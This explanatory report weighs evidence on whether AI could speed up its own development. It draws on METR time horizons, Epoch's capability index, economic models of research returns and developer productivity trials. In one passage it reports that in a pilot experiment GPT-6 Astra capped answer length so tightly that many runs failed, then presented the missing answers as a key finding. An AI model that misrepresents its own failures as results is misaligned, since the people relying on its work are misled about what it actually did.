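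Generation times differ between parts of AI development. Designing a successor to current chip-making machines could take decades and improving the main training run takes months, while an agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more. Developers could shorten this cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

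If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress would first speed up as AI took over from people, then settle into steady but much faster exponential growth, and finally level off as it neared some limit. That limit could be the best possible use of current chips, a lack of training data in some fields, or a weakness in the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore end well short of the greatest physically possible intelligence.

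Rapid progress can still be dangerous without continued acceleration. An AI workforce that multiplied the human pace by ten would deliver a decade of progress each year, even if the pace never increased after the initial jump. Ord's result also means an explosion would be harder to recognise. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential. This would not show that a singularity was coming, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

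### Whether AI can do all the research

The argument for an explosion needs three premises. AI must be able to do all or nearly all AI R&D, research labour must be what limits progress, and the returns to research must stay above the threshold long enough to matter.

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, think AI R&D may be automated before most other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. If METR's time horizons keep growing as they have since 2024, then by mid-2028 models will complete projects that take people several months. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

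In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, because each attempt produces a number. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert writes that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which is a different skill from optimizing one number.

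Lambert accepts that models will be central to AI development, but expects friction to weaken the loop at every step. The more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more the agents repeat each other's work, which would be a low λ in Jones's equation. Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

A simple calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check.

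Whether a spurt ends depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The model does not show that real automation will be fast enough, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If they are right, the timing of an explosion may depend on when somebody fixes that weakness, which trends in coding speed would not show.

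### Whether researchers or chips limit progress

Full automation would make research labour far more abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the same chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to free up the chips.

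All those researchers would need chips to run experiments, and the supply of chips would not have multiplied. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of staff and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

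The worked case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 shows why experiment size matters so much. If labour and experiments contribute equally to research, doubling only one of them raises total effort by about 41%.

If a useful experiment must always be a fixed fraction of the size of a full training run, better algorithms do not let the company run more experiments. They make each experiment more powerful, but they do the same for the full run it has to imitate. Because AI labour grows while the number of experiments stays the same, effort rises only with the square root of *A*. This halves the effective λ to 0.3, which is below β, so progress slows down.

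If experiments can instead stay at a fixed level of capability, each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, so the company can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then grow together, the effective λ is 0.6 again, and progress accelerates.

Evidence supports both possibilities. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which favours small experiments. But the advantage of some methods, including the Transformer, grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because firms whose compute grows every year have little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Such firms might find some if their compute stopped growing. This explanation is plausible, but it has not been tested at the frontier.

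*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that existing data cannot settle disputes like this. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much more progress they think they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

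A shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion that depends on software alone, but not necessarily other kinds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Forethought, describes additional feedback loops in which AI designs better chips and eventually automates the factories that make them. These loops could drive an explosion if the software loop is too weak to do so. They would be much slower, since building factories takes years, and outsiders could track the supply of chips.

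Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. A shortage of text may not limit AI R&D, because agents can quickly test a change and learn from the result. Doing so is much harder in fields such as biology.

### Whether returns stay high enough

The best available estimates of the return to research come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report central values of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals are very wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below the threshold.

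Chan and colleagues use the averages from these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to project what would happen after full automation. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

That projection depends both on the ratio λ/β being above 1, which makes progress accelerate, and on the difference between λ and β, which determines how sharply it accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, which is still within the range of the central estimates. But starting from the same four and a half months, progress would take five years to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would have to improve 10-billion-fold along the way. Algorithms might reach their physical limits long before that.

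The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones assumed that λ could not exceed 1. One likely reason for the high value is that compute was growing quickly in the same years, so the calculation attributes to researchers some gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the estimated returns upwards. They also say the true returns could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and because a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

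Sceptics expect each further step in AI to take more research effort, as it has in semiconductors. Naam thinks keeping up the pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Lambert makes a related argument using the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

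METR directly measured diminishing returns for AI agents at making a small language model train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of each run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more copies of the same model adds little. The result is less informative about the whole loop, in which each generation of agents is better than the last and might get further before stalling.

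Chan and colleagues disagree with Naam less about the present than their conclusions suggest. They agree with him that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. They disagree about whether the loop is strengthening faster than research is getting harder.

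### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these questions in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were in academia, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But in 16 interviews, participants expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. They raised limits on compute in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate.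 Two of them thought generating ideas would be easy and picking out the good ones would be the real obstacle.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Some participants noted that companies have investors to impress. Each group may have better information on some points and worse incentives on others.

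The reasons participants gave are more useful than the study's numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but about six in seven did not take part, and they found some participants through others' recommendations. One researcher developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for some of the comparisons. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

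The study's wording may also have mattered. In its main definition of an intelligence explosion, each AI develops the next one faster than it was itself developed, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". These are different outcomes in Jones's equation, where growth is exponential when λ equals β and every doubling takes as long as the one before. Two participants who both expected an "explosion" could therefore have disagreed about whether progress would accelerate at all.

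## Why benchmark scores can rise fast without recursive self-improvement

In 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about twice as fast as before. The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI agents were not yet good enough to do much AI research. People must therefore have caused nearly all of the speed-up, so a steeper trend in scores does not by itself show that the feedback loop has become strong.

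### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's measure starts with people. The organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses estimates for tasks that nobody has timed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

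chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* grows. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance is a half when *t* equals *h*. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a regular employee might need much less time. Success rates also vary a lot between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had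 a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

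| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, the horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2023 and every three months since 2024. The faster pace appears on both sets of tasks, but part of the change comes from how the horizon is measured. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

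The measure also now has too few hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes on the new tasks, with an interval from under three hours to just over twelve. Its successor reached about twelve hours within months. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

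### How Epoch AI builds one scale from many benchmarks

The ECI avoids saturation by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is, and a model tested only on the hard one can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks as its inputs.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

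expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the table of results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

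The calculation uses only benchmark results. It includes no information about a model's training compute, release date or developer, or about who did the research.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress.

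A difference of a few points can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's published score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 soon after its release to 169 in November, probably because new benchmark results and a new statistical method changed the fit. A single score can also hide how much a model's ability varies by subject. Jaeho Lee calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, when the model's overall score was still 166. The model scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 despite a lower overall score.

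### Chips, training methods, data and staff

Developers can speed up progress on either measure just by spending more. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the estimated range since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Then investors put in more money and training compute grows ninefold a year instead, so effective compute grows 27-fold. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, the new trend is steeper by a factor of

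ln 27 / ln 13.5 = 3.30 / 2.60 ≈ 1.27

The trend is 27% steeper even though AI has contributed nothing. If AI systems had instead doubled the growth factor of efficiency from three to six, effective compute would also have grown 27-fold and the scores would have been the same. An observer would need to know the company's inputs to tell the two cases apart.

The result does not depend much on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of up to tenfold a year, and at that rate the same increase in compute makes the trend 18% steeper.

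Spending of this kind can't continue for long, though. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its largest training run starts at 2% of that total and grows ninefold a year, the run will need 7% of the total after one year, 26% after two and 93% after three. The slower growth in chips also makes extra compute a poor explanation for faster progress across the whole industry since 2024, though a single company can still do one unusually large run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspected that Claude Mythos Preview came from such a run, because it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so might have been about five times larger. In past models, a fivefold rise in training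 compute went with a gain of about ten ECI points.

A change in training methods is the leading explanation for the 2024 speed-up. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. From late 2024, companies used it to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reinforcement learning had previously used only a small part of the training budget, so companies could increase it many times over without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. No slowdown was visible in the ECI by November 2026. Even if the speed-up is temporary, two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would make time horizons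 about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

Reasoning models also use more compute when answering, which can raise scores without any change to the model. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time, and a program can check its answers. With five independent attempts, the model finds a correct answer 83% of the time. People disagree about how much of the recent progress came from using extra compute when answering.

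AI developers can also buy training data from firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI, though Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much developers spend on it. Better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-time boost, but developers can keep adding new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If those tasks closely resemble a benchmark, a model's score may rise much more than its usefulness. The leading companies have also been doubling or tripling their staff every year, which speeds up research through ordinary human effort.

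Sales can create a feedback loop in which AI does no research. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more training compute, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that, if it is strong enough, progress can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors still funded most of these companies' spending, but investors respond to revenue. Outsiders can observe this loop much more easily than one inside a company's research department, because it depends on customers and chip factories.

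### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the unit used to measure it. The table shows a hypothetical series of models whose ECI score rises by 14 points every year while their time horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | |
| 1 | 154 | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 | 168 | 48 hours | 41 hours |
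| 3 | 182 | 330 hours | about 280 hours |

The ECI graph is a straight line. The time horizon is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it curves sharply upward when plotted in hours. The pace of research could stay the same throughout these three years. Percentage gains in ECI scores aren't meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the scale's fixed points. A gain of 14 points is 10% of 140 and 8% of 168, but if Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, both percentages would be about 1%.

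A time horizon can even grow faster than exponentially while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model has a constant 10% chance, in each hour's worth of a task, of making a mistake it cannot recover from. Its 50% horizon is then 6.6 hours. If developers cut that chance by two percentage points a year, the horizon rises to 8.3 hours after one year, then to 11, 17 and 34 hours over the next three, and becomes infinite in the fifth year, when the chance reaches zero.

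Todd notes that many people expect the measure to grow faster than exponentially for a similar reason. They think a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that a junior developer who can finish tasks that take several weeks is not necessarily ready to guide a million-line project for years. The measurements give the objection some support. If mistakes were equally likely in every hour, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about twelve hours and the 80% horizon only about one hour, which suggests that the model fails some tasks for reasons other than their length.

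The trend can also look different at the two success rates. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought that the 80% horizon had risen quickly up to OpenAI's o3 model and then returned to its earlier slope. The 50% horizon showed no such clear slowdown.

Individual benchmarks vary even more. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 in Epoch AI's formula, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. If a model that scores 20% on both improves by 14 ECI points, its expected score rises to about 83% on ARC-AGI but only 43% on WeirdML. A news story would describe this improvement as a breakthrough if it reported the ARC-AGI score, but as solid progress if it reported the WeirdML score.

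The theory of self-sustaining acceleration avoids part of this problem. The 15% threshold from Cunningham and colleagues is per ECI point, but a different scale would not change whether the loop sustains itself. If each point were half as large, the same gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would add about half as much to research, so the total effect on research would stay the same.

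### Tasks that are easy to check

Benchmark designers have to mark thousands of answers cheaply, so they choose tasks that a program can grade. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks like these, so models get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Scores can therefore overstate how much models have improved at everything else.

In software, the gap can be large. SWE-bench Verified gives models real bug reports and uses automatic tests to check whether their fixes work. METR's *Notes* describe a comparison in which the software's maintainers judged the fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result partly reflects how people use the models.

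In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is far larger on companies' internal work. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own staff gave to models. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The best models available at the start of September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

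These ratios probably overstate what benchmarks miss. The longer horizons are extrapolated well beyond what METR considers reliable. Staff may also give a model tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses, and a few of those can make an 80% success rate unreachable at almost any task length. Redwood Research, using a 50% success rate, put the gap at only two to three times. Even that smaller gap makes a benchmark trend a poor guide to when models will be able to do a given job.

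Cunningham and colleagues include this unevenness in their model by separating *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. So algorithmic efficiency and narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability did not.

For broad capability to accelerate too, the total strength of the research loop plus one further term must be greater than 1. That term is the percentage change in how strongly broad capability responds to efficiency for each 1% rise in efficiency. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates, but the response weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency because other fields lack data. The sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is too low. Each time efficiency rises tenfold,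 its growth rate increases by about 58%, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 21%. The researchers acknowledge that the sharp division is a simplification, and a narrow system might well discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

Epoch AI has tested the broader kind of ability on its own employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Staff graded the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but that every piece of work would have needed revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot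 experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs could not return one, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, and a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always show them failing the rest. This selection does less to explain the 17-point gap, which implies that two models with similar ECI scores can differ greatly in how useful they are to a research organisation.

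Judging which research is worth doing may be the most important skill that benchmarks miss. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%, so the results do not show that newer models are worse, but they also show no sign of the steady improvement visible in the ECI.

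### Famous theorems as a test case

Large AI gains in one ability, such as mathematics, can be weak evidence about the pace of AI development. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the forum writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Steady progress can produce a burst like this. Suppose, as a rough analogy, that the ECI formula applied to open problems, with the same slope as ARC-AGI. A model 14 points below a problem's difficulty would have a 5% chance of solving it, a model at the same level 50%, and a model 14 points above it 95%. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, a model that improves by 14 points a year would go from solving almost none of them to solving almost all of them in two years. The change would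 seem sudden to mathematicians, even though capability had grown at a constant rate.

The proofs also don't show how the models became so good. Human researchers may have given the models far more practice on problems with checkable proofs, or AI systems may have found better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that a narrow acceleration might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The events of November fit that description, but they fit ordinary reinforcement learning equally well, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

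A theorem could be more direct evidence of faster AI development if it reduced the computation needed for training. The closest candidate is OpenAI's AI-generated proof, also from November, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. Earlier record-setting methods were slower than ordinary ones at any size that chips handle in practice. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel solved no famous problem, but it did more for the next model by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

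The proofs are still relevant to AI research, because a model that can sustain a long and original argument may be able to do the same when it analyses a training method. But its record in number theory isn't enough to show that it does, so somebody has to measure its contribution to training methods.

### When a steeper trend is evidence

Benchmarks most deserve to be taken seriously when they test coding and machine learning, because an AI system needs those skills to improve its successor. METR's tasks cover both, which is why Todd calls the time horizon his favourite single benchmark. He also gives more weight to Anthropic's internal version of the ECI than to Epoch AI's, which he thinks depends more on mathematics at the high end. The bias towards checkable tasks also matters less here, since much of the work of improving algorithms is easy to check. A benchmark that overstates progress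 in law or management could still be a fair guide to progress in making training code run faster.

Scores can also reveal a change of pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, argues that its method can detect rapid accelerations, including any caused by automated AI research. Epoch AI notes in its summary that the paper tested only a simple case with a single breakpoint, and that real accelerations may be more gradual. Small changes would be hard to see. Compared with a pace of 14 points a year, the 27% steeper trend in the earlier example would put the best model only about four points higher after a year, and GPT-6 Astra's published score moved by three points. Doubling the pace would add another 14 points in a year, which would be obvious.

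The 2024 speed-up was of that size, and it appeared in both the ECI and the time horizon, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of tasks. Its date is less certain, since Todd and *METR Time Horizons* put it in early 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, while Epoch AI's later estimate puts it in September. If the earlier date is right, reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation.

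In nostalgebraist's analysis of the trend by company, only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, by enough to speed up the industry-wide record as well. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If better training methods had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI research assistance had then doubled it again, a company that benefited from both should be improving at four times its original rate, but neither company's scores show that. The simplest explanation, according to nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

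This explanation is a serious alternative to AI assistance as the cause of the 2025 change, but it rests on only a few noisy data points for each company. Two changes of similar size can also have different causes. Anthropic could have begun using reinforcement learning and AI assistance at about the same time, with each contributing part of the increase.

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have made six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd considered four explanations: the result might be a fluke, it might come from one very large training run, the model might have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He found the first two most plausible, and proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 was above it in November, which makes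 a fluke less likely. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's possible contribution to research when discussing Fable 5.2's score, but caution that the score is "just one data point".

More data points would help to separate the explanations, because they predict different curves. After a switch to a better training method, the trend should become steeper once, stay straight for a while, and perhaps flatten as the easy gains run out. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper even when compute, data and staff grow no faster than before. A company could make this testable by publishing those inputs alongside its scores.

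AI could also be contributing to progress even if the trend is straight. As better algorithms get harder to find, AI assistance might be all that keeps the pace from falling.

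## How much AI speeds up research work, and how much of that reaches AI progress

Researchers also try to measure AI's help directly, because benchmark scores don't show who did the research behind a model. They time people, ask them how much more they get done with AI, or count what they produce. For example, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

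That does not mean Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast, because some of the gain is lost at each step between writing code and improving models. AI-written code gets tasks done sooner, which raises a researcher's total output. More research output improves algorithms faster, and better algorithms make models more capable.

### From faster coding to faster progress

The speed-up on a single task is the time a person needs without AI, divided by the time that person spends on it with AI:

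task speed-up = time by hand / (time instructing + time checking and fixing)

If a program takes eight hours to write by hand, and the programmer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and 45 minutes checking its work, the speed-up is eightfold. If checking takes three hours and 45 minutes instead, the speed-up is only twofold, however quickly the agent wrote the code.

Researchers do other things besides coding. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of their time, AI makes it *g* times faster, and they keep doing the same mix of work. Then

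labour output = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*)

If coding takes up half the work time and becomes eight times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.78. Work that used to fill a 40-hour week would take 22.5 hours.

Better algorithms also require experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress follows a square-root rule:

algorithmic progress = √(labour output × experiment compute)

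With no extra compute for experiments, algorithms improve √1.78, or about 1.33, times as fast as before.

Capability also depends on training compute, which keeps growing at its old rate in this example. If *a* is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

overall progress = 1 + *a* × (algorithmic progress − 1)

When algorithmic efficiency triples every year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the algorithmic share of progress, *a*, is ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 42%. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 33% therefore makes overall progress 1 + 0.42 × 0.33, or about 1.14, times as fast. Effective compute then grows about 19-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold.

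In this illustration, making coding eight times faster makes AI progress 14% faster. That gain would fade as research got harder, unless AI kept becoming more useful. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Labour output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Coding takes a quarter of research time | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
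| Coding takes no time at all | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| AI also makes the other half of the work 1.5 times as fast | 2.53 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Labour has a third of the weight and experiments two-thirds | 1.78 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Algorithmic efficiency was already growing tenfold a year | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

Once coding takes an eighth of the time it used to, little coding time is left to save, so a modest improvement in the rest of the work speeds up research more than making coding instant would.

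The weight on labour is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the weight on each input equals its share of the spending. The square-root rule therefore describes a company that spends equally on researchers and experiments. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which the fifth row uses. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

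None of these rows includes a hard compute bottleneck, in which extra labour is nearly useless without more experiments. They also leave out any work that faster researchers duplicate. Ignoring duplication is more reasonable for a person who works twice as fast than for a team that has doubled in size, because one person usually remembers what they have already tried.

Because of these details, two people who agree on how much AI helps researchers could still disagree about how close a company is to a safety threshold. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour output under the square-root rule. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies Greenblatt's weights directly to the overall pace, with no separate allowance for training compute, and finds that about 3.5 times the labour output is enough.

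### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure a task speed-up is a randomized trial. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

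The tools have changed too much since then for the slowdown to be evidence about today's models. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect.

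METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people.

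This can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 9.5 hours each and the other four take two hours each. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial would measure a time saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten is 35%.

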